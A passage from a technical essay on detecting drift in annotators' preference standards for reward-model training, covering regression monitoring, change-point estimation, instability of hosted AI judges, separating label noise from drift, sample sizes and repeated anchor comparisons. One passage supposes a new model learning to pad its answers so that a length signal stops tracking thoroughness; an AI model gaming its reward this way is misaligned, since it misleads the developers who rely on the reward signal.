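Nie and colleagues used a simpler form of monitoring, comparing chosen and rejected responses on features such as length, number of emojis and stock phrases like "I feel like...". They wanted to stop the language model from picking up superficial habits, and a simple comparison may be enough for that. But it depends too much on the mix of responses to be a good test for changing standards. Suppose annotators prefer a hedged response to an unhedged one 60% of the time. If one pair in ten contains exactly one hedged response, hedging is two percentage points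 more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. If a new model hedges more often and four pairs in ten differ in this way, the gap grows to eight points with no change in preference. The regression avoids this particular problem because its coefficients depend on what annotators choose when the responses differ, not on how often they differ.

Meta also filtered out some pairs whose responses differed in length or emoji count, to keep the reward model from learning to reward these features. That makes sense for training, but such pairs are the best evidence of how annotators judge length, so a developer who uses a similar filter would need to set some of them aside for monitoring.

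### Features that nobody measured

The regression can only identify features that the developer included. Suppose annotators begin to check citations, but the developer doesn't measure whether citations are correct. As in the earlier example of length and accuracy, the developer may attribute the change to a measured feature that correlates with false citations. If no measured feature does, only γ is likely to fall, and the annotators will seem careless when they are applying a new standard.

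A coefficient can also change when the annotators' standard has not. Suppose annotators care about thoroughness and not about length, and the developer measures only length. In March, responses are longer when they cover more of the question. By September, a new model has learned to pad its answers, and length is a poor indicator of thoroughness. The coefficient for length drops towards zero, although annotators still want the same thing. Including the frozen model's margin helps if that model scores thoroughness accurately, but not if it also gives higher scores to padded answers.

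A second reward model can reveal changes that no listed feature captures. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar et al., 2024) applies this idea to systems that predict things like equipment failures. Experts label at most about 1% of the recent data, a program trains an "inspector" model on those labels, and a standard detector monitors how often the inspector disagrees with the original model. On a dataset from the telecoms company Ericsson, the method had 57.1% better precision than the best earlier method of its kind and used 99% fewer labels.

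Preference data already comes with labels, so a developer can train one reward model on the March labels and another on the September labels, then have both score the same pairs. Because the models read the full text, the September model can learn how raters treat citations even if nobody has listed citations as a feature. The developer can then read the pairs on which the models disagree most and may see what they have in common.

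Two reward models will normally disagree somewhat even when trained on the same data, so a developer should also train two models on different halves of the March labels and use their disagreement as a baseline. The comparison is least reliable on pairs unlike anything in one of the two training sets, because the model trained on that set has to extrapolate.

### Estimating when the standard changed

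Comparing two periods requires a date for dividing the labels, but the date of a silent change is unknown. Change-point estimation estimates it from data the developer has already collected. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method for the Bradley-Terry model. The method assumes that people repeatedly compare the same n items, that each item has a score, and that the scores are constant except for sudden jumps at unknown times.

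The method divides the data into periods and fits a separate set of scores to each one. More periods always fit the data at least as well, so each additional period carries a penalty γ (unrelated to the γ in the regression). The best division is the one that minimises

total log-loss over all periods + γ × number of periods

In the earlier example, annotators choose a long response over a brief one 80% of the time and later only 30% of the time. With 1,000 labels from each period, a single fit gives the long response a 55% chance of being chosen throughout and has a total loss of about 1,376. Fitting each period separately gives a combined loss of about 1,111. The method therefore reports a change if the penalty is below about 265. Li and colleagues choose the penalty by estimating the change points from every second comparison and testing the result on the rest.

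Even 1,000 comparisons can be divided into periods in 2⁹⁹⁹ ways, far too many to try. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by reusing the best divisions of shorter stretches. The best division of the first 500 comparisons consists of the best division of the first l comparisons, for some l, followed by one last period. A program that has already stored the best divisions of all shorter stretches only has to try each possible l. This means fitting about 500,000 periods for 1,000 comparisons, but about a trillion for the 1.4 million comparisons in Meta's *Llama 2* collection. With that many comparisons, a developer would have to allow changes only at certain points, such as between days. Allowing changes only between the 14 weekly batches would leave 105 periods to fit.

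Li and colleagues prove that the method finds the right number of changes, and places them accurately, if the changes are far enough apart and large enough. When people compare every pair of items equally often, the condition is roughly

Δ · κ² > C · K · n² · log(Tn) / p⁴

Δ is the smallest number of comparisons between two changes, and κ² is the smallest jump, measured as the sum of the squared changes in all the items' scores. K is the number of changes, T is the total number of comparisons, and p is a lower limit on the chance that an item wins a comparison. C is a factor that grows slowly with T.

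The n² term matters most. If a change affects only a few items, going from 10 items to 100 multiplies the required spacing by more than 100. If it affects all the scores by a similar amount, κ² grows with n, so the required spacing grows only slightly faster than the number of items. Li and colleagues argue that the n² dependence is close to the best possible because it matches a known bound for the easier problem of testing for a change at a given date.

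In simulations with 10 items and changes 500 comparisons apart, the method found the correct number of changes in all 100 trials, and its largest error in locating them in each trial averaged nine comparisons. But the changes were drastic, including one that reversed the entire ranking.

### Responses that appear only once

The method does not work if the items are individual responses from a language model. A model writes new text for nearly every prompt, so 10,000 labels may involve 20,000 responses that each appear in a single comparison. No response appears both before and after a change, so the method has no change in score to detect. The theory also fails, because it requires a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other. When the items form 10,000 separate pairs, the general version of the condition above requires infinite spacing.

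A developer can score whole language models instead of individual responses. Keeping five unchanged models in the comparisons leaves only five scores to estimate, each from many labels. If the scores jump relative to one another, the annotators' standard, the mix of prompts, or the mix of annotators has changed. But each score is an average over everything the model writes, so if annotators start to prefer its medical answers and dislike its jokes, the two changes may cancel out.

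Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, extended the method to use measured features of the items. The score of item i becomes

score(i) = αᵢ + β₁zᵢ₁ + β₂zᵢ₂ + …

where the z terms are the item's features, the β terms are their weights, and αᵢ is whatever the features do not explain. Both α and β can jump at a change point. A jump in β is what a change of weights would look like in preference data, so this version can estimate the date of a change and also indicate which criteria it involved.

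Han and Lee also choose the number of periods differently. They pick the division that gives the shortest combined description of the fitted scores and the data. In simulations with 10 items, five features and changes 700 comparisons apart, their method found the correct number of changes in 96% of trials, compared with 60% for the 2022 method, which cannot use features. The features don't account for all of the improvement, because in a comparable test without them the new method was correct in 98% of trials and the 2022 method in 85%.

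This version still estimates a separate α for each item, and its guarantees require repeated comparisons within every period. A developer could drop α and score each response by its features alone, which gives the regression described above with the date of the change as an extra unknown. No response then has to appear twice. Han and Lee's proofs do not cover this simpler model, and it is much more vulnerable to unmeasured features because it has no α to absorb them.

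### A hosted AI judge is not a fixed reference

As a reference, an AI judge (a language model that chooses between responses according to written instructions) can handle more kinds of text than a frozen reward model. But an outside company usually runs the judge and can change it at any time, whereas the developer keeps the frozen reward model as a file.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured how stable such judgments are. Five chatbot configurations scored the same 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through their ordinary chat interfaces. They scored the actions from −5 to +5 for long-term effect on the United States.

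Most of the day-to-day variation was small. Two identical requests on the same day gave scores that differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Waiting until the next day added 0.08 to 0.20 points to that difference, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to a new random order of the items. For four of the five configurations, waiting another 24 days added at most 0.14 points.

Changes to the services themselves had larger effects, and Vasilyev identified three of them:

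- **Mistral** moved the account to a new version of its chat service on 27 September. The average distance of the scores from zero fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. In the interface, the main signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.
- **Claude Sonnet 5** reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual on six days in September. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial.
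- **Claude Opus 5** became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Depending on the effort setting, 8% or 14% of its scores for the actions were zero, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Its answers about itself did not change, and neither did the system prompt that Anthropic publishes.

These scores were for policies in consumer apps, so they do not show how often a judge of paired responses would reverse its choice. But a judge that becomes more neutral, as Opus 5 did, might declare more ties or choose less reliably. If annotators started disagreeing with it more often that week, the developer could easily blame the annotators.

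Developers can avoid the risk of a host changing the model by running a downloaded model on their own computers, with fixed instructions and settings. Dated versions of hosted models are safer than names that always point to the latest version, but the host may still change how it runs them. Only eight of the supposedly fixed models on Chatbot Arena passed Chen and colleagues' strict test for stable answer length, though some of the others may have failed because the prompts changed.

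A developer who has to use a hosted judge can send it the same few hundred stored pairs every day, in the same order and with the same instructions. Some verdicts will change by chance. If many more than usual change on the day the judge starts to disagree with the annotators, the judge is the more likely source of the drift.

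## Telling drift from noise

Annotators sometimes press the wrong button, misread a response, or pick at random because neither answer appeals to them. This label noise makes choices vary even when nobody's standard has changed, and the amount of noise can rise or fall. Before concluding that an alarm reflects a new standard, a developer needs to check whether annotators applying the old standard less carefully could have produced the same labels.

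### How random errors change the choices

In the simplest model, errors flip every label with the same probability e, whichever response the annotator meant to choose. Statisticians call this symmetric noise, and Wu's random label swaps were an example of it. If annotators really prefer response A with probability p, the formula for those swaps simplifies to a recorded share of

p′ = (1 − 2e)p + e

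Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

so noise multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. If errors flip 20% of the labels, this factor is 0.6. A true share of 80% becomes 68%, 30% becomes 38%, and 50% stays where it is. As long as e is below one half, the factor is positive, and the response that most people prefer still wins most of the labels. Drift has no such limit. In the earlier example of accuracy and warmth, a change of weights took A from 60% to 35%.

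An annotator who picks at random will half the time give the label they would have given anyway, so if 40% of labels are random picks, e is 20%.

A loss of decisiveness also pulls choices towards 50%, but it affects obvious pairs differently. When a response beats its rival by a margin of 4, annotators choose it 98% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers this to 79%, while halving the decisiveness d lowers it only to 88%. On a close pair that starts at 60%, the same changes give 56% and 55%, which are nearly impossible to tell apart.

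Real errors are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. Noise that varies from pair to pair still can't reverse a majority if, on each pair, it flips votes for either response at the same rate and that rate is below one half.

Errors that favour one side can reverse a majority. Suppose careful annotators choose the longer of two responses 40% of the time, but a fifth of all annotators stop reading and always pick the longer one. The longer response is then preferred in 0.8 × 40% + 20% = 52% of the labels. If the habit lasts, it is a change of standard, even though the new standard is unjustified.

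### Why anonymous labels cannot separate noise from a split

Suppose instead that nobody makes errors, but a share q of the annotators adopts the opposite preference on a pair. They now choose A with probability 1 − p, and the pooled share is

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = (1 − 2q)p + q

This is the noise formula with q in place of e. If A falls from 80% to 68%, everyone may have started to make errors on a fifth of their labels, or a fifth of the annotators may have reversed their preferences. The fitted margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75 in both cases, and even a million anonymous labels would only measure the 68% more precisely, not show which explanation is right. Errors call for better checking or clearer pages, but a split among annotators means deciding whose preference the reward model should learn.

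Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Their model also includes annotators with no preference whom the interface forces to choose between A and B, which they represent as a fair coin toss. An even split could then come from people who choose differently each time, from two camps that never change their minds, or from a workforce with no preference. A test that uses only anonymous choices to tell two of these cases apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

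The proof is about a single set of labels, but it also applies to comparing March with September. The developer has only one share per pair for each month, so they can see that the share changed but not why.

Published noise rates have the same ambiguity. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that its estimation method classified 125,334 of 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, or 39%, as noisy. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement is not simple noise, so many of those labels may accurately record a minority view.

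### Evidence that can separate them

**Annotator identities** help if each person has judged many pairs of the same kind. Suppose 100 annotators each judge 50 pairs in which an accurate response competes with a warmer one. Each used to choose the accurate response about 40 times. The table gives three changes, each of which would lower the pooled share of accurate choices from 80% to 68%.

| What changed | Accurate response chosen, out of 50 |
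|---|---|
| Everyone makes errors on 20% of labels | Nearly all annotators between 27 and 41 |
| 40 annotators start to choose at random | 60 annotators near 40, the others near 25 |
| 20 annotators reverse their preference | 80 annotators near 40, the others near 10 |

Random choice would give 25, and only the reversal puts a group well below that. If each annotator gave only one label, knowing who gave which label would add nothing.

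Statisticians often model such differences by giving each annotator a separate decisiveness parameter. Liu and colleagues consider a single number per person restrictive, because someone may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. A single number also can't represent the reversal if it must be positive, because changing it never moves the probability of a choice across 50%. A developer who fits this model might therefore classify the 20 converts as extremely careless.

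**Repeated judgments** help even when each annotator has judged few pairs. If the cause is random error, each person chooses A with probability 68% every time, so two labels on the same pair disagree 43.5% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32), whether they come from one annotator or two. If the cause is a split, each person still has an 80% or 20% chance of choosing A, so one person's two labels disagree only 32% of the time, while labels from two different people still disagree 43.5% of the time.

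Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates equals half of what they call persistent disagreement. To measure persistent disagreement, they code a choice of A as +1 and B as −1, average each annotator's choices, and take the variance of those averages across annotators. Here the averages are +0.6 for four fifths of the annotators and −0.6 for the rest. The variance is 0.23, and half of that is 0.115, which matches the gap of 11.5 percentage points.

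If the developer already knows the 43.5% accurately, about 140 repeated judgments give an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. The repeats must be far enough apart that annotators don't remember their first answers, because remembering makes them agree with themselves more often, which would make random error look like a split. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items in between.

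Neither method works if all the annotators' preferences shift in the same way. Suppose each annotator comes to value warmth a little more, and each one's chance of choosing the accurate response falls from 80% to 68%. Their individual counts and repeated judgments would look the same as under random error.

The pattern across pairs can still reveal the change. The next table uses the earlier example of an annotator who weighed accuracy at 1 and warmth at 0.4. It compares errors on 20% of labels with a fifth of the annotators switching to weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for warmth.

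| First response compared with the second | Before | Errors on 20% of labels | A fifth of annotators reweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate by 1, less warm by 1.5 | 60% | 56% | 55% |
| More accurate by 1, equally warm | 73% | 64% | 71% |
| Equally accurate, warmer by 1.5 | 65% | 59% | 67% |

The first row would hardly distinguish drift from noise. In the last row, errors lower the share, while the new weights raise it. Symmetric noise that has grown since the baseline period can't move any choice's share further from 50%. A share that crosses 50% or moves away from it is therefore much better evidence of a new standard than one that only moves towards it.

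Attention checks are bad at detecting a change of standard, but they help distinguish drift from noise. Their right answers are obvious, so failures measure carelessness. If annotators still fail only 1% of these checks while the result on a close comparison drops from 80% to 68%, a rise in errors across all pairs does not explain the drop. Annotators could still be making more errors on difficult pairs alone.

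### How many labels a small change needs

Suppose the rate at which annotators contradict a frozen reward model rises from 30% to 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs, in each period, about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750 labels

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A project that collects 500 labels a week would need seven or eight weeks of data on each side of the change.

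Noise sharply increases the number of labels needed. If errors flip 20% of the labels in both periods, the rates become 38% and 39.8%, and the difference shrinks to 60% of its former size. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the smaller difference alone requires about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). The variance also rises a little, which brings the total to about 11,500.

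Dependence between labels can cost even more. When an analysis treats related observations as independent, the usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests that reuse the same prompt templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the test carries only about 29% of the information that its size suggests.

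For preference labels, a group can be all the labels from one annotator. If each annotator provides 200 labels and the correlation within each group is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98.

| Labels | Needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Independent, no added errors | 3,750 |
| Errors flip 20% | 11,500 |
| 200 per annotator, correlation 0.02 | 18,700 |

At a contradiction rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.02 means that annotators' personal rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so one person might contradict the reward model 24% of the time and another 36%. That seems plausible, but the 0.02 is only an illustration. A developer can estimate the real figure only if the data identifies the annotators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that it doesn't always. Even with a correlation this small, one annotator can never contribute more information than 50 independent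 labels would, however many they produce. Hiring more people therefore helps more than asking the same people for more labels.

The fivefold increase applies when different annotators work in the two periods. If the same annotators work in both and each keeps the same personal rate, comparing each annotator with themselves removes most of the increase.

"No significant change" is weak evidence of stability when there are few labels. With 500 independent labels in each period, the test has only an 18% chance of detecting the three-point rise. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, makes the same argument about model comparisons. An evaluator needs about 730 judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting that a 56% win rate differs from 50%. In the Chatbot Arena data that Lee examined, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes were within ten points of an even split,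 close enough that detecting a difference takes hundreds of votes or more.

Lee also proves that if a difference is spread evenly across kinds of prompts, no way of distributing the judgments helps much. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, it can help to screen every kind briefly and then focus on the ones that seem to differ. A change in the criteria's weights may well be concentrated, because it mostly affects pairs where the criteria conflict.

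Suppose the three-point rise comes entirely from one kind of pair, which makes up a tenth of the stream and whose contradiction rate jumps from 30% to 60%. To test that kind alone, the developer needs about 40 of its labels in each period, which they would get from about 400 labels overall. If they don't know which kind changed and test 20 kinds with a correspondingly stricter threshold, they need about 75 labels of each kind. For a kind that makes up a tenth of the stream, that takes about 750 labels overall, still a fifth of the original requirement.

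### How much annotators contradict themselves

These calculations assume that the amount of noise is known and that it isn't biased in either direction. Experiments by Ghafouri and colleagues on PRISM and PluriHarms suggest that the noise is large and may be biased in one direction. Both datasets contain ratings on scales from 0 or 1 to 100 rather than choices between responses, so the results don't translate directly into error rates for preference labels.

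The researchers compared the ratings one person gave to two very similar items, and counted the pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in the main analysis, but about 55% were in a robustness check that used a much larger set of pairs. The PRISM rate therefore depends heavily on which items count as similar.

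They then examined 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. In 25, the researchers judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference, as with a routine reply to "Hello". In 14, people had reasonable grounds for either rating. For example, one annotator rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. In four cases, the annotator seemed confused about the task.

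Rewording a prompt sometimes changed people's ratings greatly in PluriHarms. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. When two prompts asked for the same thing, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. That figure is based on only three pairs of prompts, which one researcher judged equivalent.

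To test whether inconsistency has a direction, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the rest, which is the gap mentioned earlier. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

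The earlier figure of 18.6% of majority verdicts reversed by filtering comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the 18.6% seems to combine both counts. Either percentage is large for a change that involves no new ratings.

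It is less clear that the ratio measures instability. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes a question about preventing self-harm from a request for methods will have high variance within that theme. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have drawn finer distinctions and approved of more prompts as a result.

The practical risk for drift detection is the same under either reading. If the share of high-ratio annotators rises from 50% to 70%, the average harm rating falls by about 2.6 points, although no individual annotator has changed. A change of topic could similarly change the amount of noise. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio, differences between annotators about a tenth, and traits such as age or education almost nothing.

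### Why shuffled data gives the wrong threshold

A common way to set an alarm threshold is to take labels from a stable period, shuffle them many times, and choose a threshold that the shuffled data rarely crosses. Shuffling removes any change over time, but it also breaks up work shifts, weekly topics and runs of labels from one annotator. Labels in their original order can therefore vary much more than shuffled ones, even when the labeling standard hasn't changed.

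Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured how badly this can go wrong. They trained a classifier on the early data from each of two datasets common in drift benchmarks, flight delays and Australian electricity prices, and then froze it. Their detector tracked the classifier's accuracy separately on each true class (for example, delayed and punctual flights), giving more weight to recent examples. It raised an alarm when the two accuracies moved too far from their starting values.

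The researchers set the detectors' threshold so that 5% of runs on shuffled data would raise a false alarm. When they ran the detectors on streams that kept the original order within each class and had no artificial change, between 68% and 99% of runs raised an alarm. Setting the threshold on data in its original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to detect a change when the researchers scrambled the classifier's most important inputs.

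To find out how much of the problem came from dependence, Prati and de Faria estimated how much correlation between nearby examples inflated the variance of the detector's averages. A formula that used only the correlation between immediate neighbours underestimated the inflation, because correlation faded slowly with distance. For one class in the electricity data, that formula gave an inflation of 5.3, while the full calculation gave 20.8. They then scaled down the test statistics to correct for the inflation and kept the original threshold.

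| Stream | False alarms before and after the correction | Introduced change detected before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 99%, then 22–25% | 91–97%, then 9–29% |
| Flight delays | 73–78%, then 45–51% | 91–95%, then 60–81% |

Dependence therefore explains some of the false alarms. Prati and de Faria attribute the rest to real changes in the inputs within each class, which the experiment could not separate from the change they had introduced. So some of the "false" alarms were responses to real drift, though not the drift the detector was supposed to find.

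A developer who calibrates a CUSUM on shuffled March labels runs the same risk. Calibrating on whole days or weeks in their original order is safer, but everything that happened in March then counts as normal. If the standard was already sliding in March, a similar slide in September won't exceed the new threshold. The developer can't determine from the March labels alone how much of their variation to ignore.

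A shifting mix of classes causes false alarms even when examples are independent of one another. In Prati and de Faria's simulations, one classifier was right on 90% of positive examples and 70% of negative ones. When positives fall from half of the stream to a tenth, its error rate rises from 20% to 28%, although its accuracy on each class is unchanged. When DDM monitored the overall error rate, such shifts raised its chance of at least one false alarm by as much as 70 percentage points. Detectors that tracked each class separately showed essentially no increase.

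Preference labels divide naturally by type of prompt or by the reward model's margin, for the same reason that calibration bands were useful. Dividing them by the label itself makes less sense, because which response appears as A is usually arbitrary.

A second test can filter out some false alarms. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) runs a sensitive detector that needs no labels, and requests labels only when the detector raises an alarm. One version trains a classifier on the labels from one side of the suspected change and tests it on the other side. The alarm is accepted only if the error is unusual compared with the same test on shuffled labels. The extra step lowers the false alarm rate but misses some real changes.

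For preference data, the first step would have to use the labels too, since text alone can't reveal a silent change in the annotators' standard. The second step has the same weakness as any test based on shuffling. If a bad work shift caused the alarm, labels from that shift may well confirm it. Fresh labels from other annotators, or from the same ones a week later, would be a better check.

### Whether a change has to last

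Many definitions separate drift from noise by duration. Khan and Sadaoui require a new concept to remain stable for some time. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes a formal version in which the new concept must last for at least two points in time, which excludes momentary disturbances.

Requiring a high contradiction rate two weeks in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If the weeks are independent and nothing changes, the weekly rate will be more than two standard errors above the baseline by chance about once in 44 weeks. Both weeks in a given pair will exceed that limit about once in 1,900 pairs. The protection is much weaker if the same annotators work in both weeks, because an unusual group will be unusual in both. A temporary team on a six-week contract can easily trigger the alarm without any change in how individuals judge.

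A rule that requires a stable new standard may never detect slow drift. If annotators grow a little less patient with long answers every week, their standard won't stabilize until the drift ends. A looser rule, which requires only that the difference from a fixed baseline persists, detects the drift late. Suppose contradictions climb from 30% to 36% over 24 weeks, with 2,000 labels a week and an alarm that goes off after two consecutive weeks more than three standard errors above the baseline. The expected rate passes that threshold in week 13, more than halfway through the change, and the alarm goes off even later.

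Researchers disagree about how to treat short changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls them blip drift and gives the example of Cyber Monday, when online shoppers behave differently for one day. A blip is a run of examples that share a temporary pattern, unlike an outlier, which is a single odd example. Some systems ignore blips because adapting to one may make them less accurate when the old pattern returns.

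That argument concerns predictions about the future, but a reward model is also trained on past labels, so the number of labels a shift affects matters more for training than the number of days it lasts. Meta's last weekly batch for *Llama 2* averaged about 35,600 labels a day, more than six times as many as the whole first batch. If a news story about a harmful chatbot answer had made annotators unusually cautious for one day at that pace, 2.5% of the entire collection would reflect the temporary standard.

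*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as a change that nobody could foresee, so regular cycles, such as hotter weather every summer, do not count. This definition works for a forecaster who knows the date, but a standard reward model doesn't receive the time of each judgment. If annotators are stricter about errors in the morning than late at night, the model learns an average of the two standards, however predictable the cycle is.

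The two-week rule would also miss the alternating teams from the earlier example, since neither team's standard lasts long enough. A developer who suspects such a cycle can compare each week with the same point in the previous cycle instead of with the week before. For a yearly pattern, this takes more than a year of labels, so a six-week contract is too short to distinguish a seasonal change from a permanent one.

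## Repeating old comparisons to test whether the judges have changed

Labels from March and September are hard to compare because they concern different responses. A developer can remove that difference by having annotators judge some of the March pairs again in September, as anchor comparisons. This keeps x fixed, since the prompt and both responses are the same. If the share of annotators choosing each response changes by more than chance would explain, P(y|x) has changed. The cause cannot be a better model, a harder prompt or an error in a frozen reward model.

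The developer also needs to show the pairs on the same page with the same instructions, and leave out questions whose right answer has changed, like the one about the South African president. Who is judging matters too, because a new team may judge old pairs differently even if no individual's judgment has changed. Chen and colleagues came close to running this test on Chatbot Arena, but they could repeat only the pairs of models, not the texts.

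### Counting reversals

Suppose a developer repeats 400 old pairs, picked at random, and 100 of the labels (25%) reverse. That total alone is not alarming, because people in the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed 32% of their choices within three days.

The direction of the reversals is more informative. In each pair, one response is longer. If annotators are merely unreliable, about as many labels should switch from the longer response to the shorter one as the other way round. If they have come to like length more, switches to the longer response should outnumber the others. McNemar's test, which Wu used to compare two reward models, measures the imbalance. With b switches in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

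(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the reversals split 50 to 50, the statistic is zero, which points to unreliability. A split of 65 to 35 in favour of the longer response gives 30²/100 = 9. If each reversal were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the annotators' preference for length has probably changed. The longer response has gained 30 of the 400 choices, or 7.5 percentage points.

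Repeating pairs also saves labels. An ordinary comparison of two periods needs about 3,750 labels per period for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change. If the pairs are repeated and a quarter of them reverse, about 2,200 per period are enough, because differences between pairs no longer add noise.

The developer has to choose which feature to sort the reversals by. If annotators have come to value warmth, and warm responses are about as long as others, the reversals will look balanced when sorted by length. The developer can also sort the same 100 reversals by warmth, hedging or refusal, but each extra test requires a stricter threshold. Even a clear result for length may reflect something correlated with it, such as thoroughness.

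McNemar's test can also miss a loss of decisiveness. If longer and shorter responses were about equally popular in March, careless judging adds reversals about equally in both directions. To detect this, the developer needs to know how often labels reverse over a short period. If 20% of labels reversed within a week in March and 25% reverse over six months, the extra five points need an explanation. Park's *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* gives a reason to check. It found that in simulated exam scoring, changes in how well raters distinguished good work from weak harmed the final classification more than changes in their severity.

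### Trend scoring in exams

Exam organisations already repeat old judgments, a practice they call trend scoring. When they reuse an essay question, they have the new raters rescore a sample of papers from the first use. If the scoring has changed too much, they may have to treat the question as two different ones or drop it.

Testing programmes often use the original scores to choose which old papers to rescore. If only 3% of papers earned the top score, a random sample of 100 would contain about three of them, too few to show whether raters still recognise top work. A programme may therefore choose equal numbers of papers at each score (a balanced design). It may also follow the original distribution (a proportional design) or mix the two, as the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large US testing programme, does.

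Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that this choice can make the usual statistics misleading because of a form of regression to the mean. Some papers with a top score deserved it, and others got it because the first rater happened to score them too high. A second rater has no reason to make the same errors, so the average score of these papers falls even if the scoring standard hasn't changed.

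*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a study from the US testing organisation ETS, gives an extreme example. A paper is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2 the second time, whatever score it received the first time. The rows differ only in their selection of 100 old papers.

| Old papers selected | First average | Second average | Raters appear | Size of paired t |
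|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | Unchanged | 0 |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter | 6.83 |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient | 4.66 |

A t above about 2 normally counts as significant, so the last two rows look like overwhelming evidence of drift. (The ETS table has the two occasions the other way round, but only this reading fits its caption, which says that the scoring behaviour is identical.)

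Real raters are more reliable than that, but the problem remains. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives the example of a question marked 0 or 1. A response that first received a 1 gets another 1 90% of the time, and a response that first received a 0 gets another 0 60% of the time. If 80% of the responses in the sample first received a 1, the second raters also give a 1 to 80%. If 90% first received a 1, the second raters give a 1 to only 85%, and if 70% did, they give a 1 to 75%.

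Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is no safer, since it also varies across these three samples (0.50, 0.41 and 0.525). The odds ratio is 13.5 in all three. It divides the odds of a second 1 after a first 1 (nine to one) by the odds of a second 1 after a first 0 (two to three). But it would detect a change in taste poorly, because if raters became stricter in a way that halved both odds, the ratio would still be 13.5.

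### The same trap in preference labels

Suppose annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time on every pair, independently each time they see it. The table shows what happens when a developer picks 400 old pairs in different ways and repeats them.

| Old labels in the sample | Longer response's share in September | Switches to shorter | Switches to longer | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
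| 240 longer, 160 shorter (like the whole dataset) | 60% | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 300 longer, 100 shorter | 60% | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| 200 longer, 200 shorter | 60% | 80 | 120 | 8 |
| 240 longer, 160 shorter | 50% | 120 | 80 | 8 |
| 200 longer, 200 shorter | 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the standard is the same as in March, but the test shows strong changes in opposite directions. In the last row, the longer response has lost ten points, but the test shows no change. The sample's equal numbers of each label hide the drop, even though balancing the labels seems fair.

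Less obvious selection rules cause similar problems, such as repeating only pairs on which three annotators agreed, or on which the label matched the frozen reward model. Both rules favour labels that were partly due to chance, so some will reverse even if the judges' standard hasn't changed. It is safe to choose pairs at random or by their text alone, such as all those in which a more cautious response competes with a more accurate one. Choosing them by the margin from a reward model trained on the same labels is slightly less safe, because the model has learned some of the noise in those labels.

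### Comparing with a second judgment from the first period

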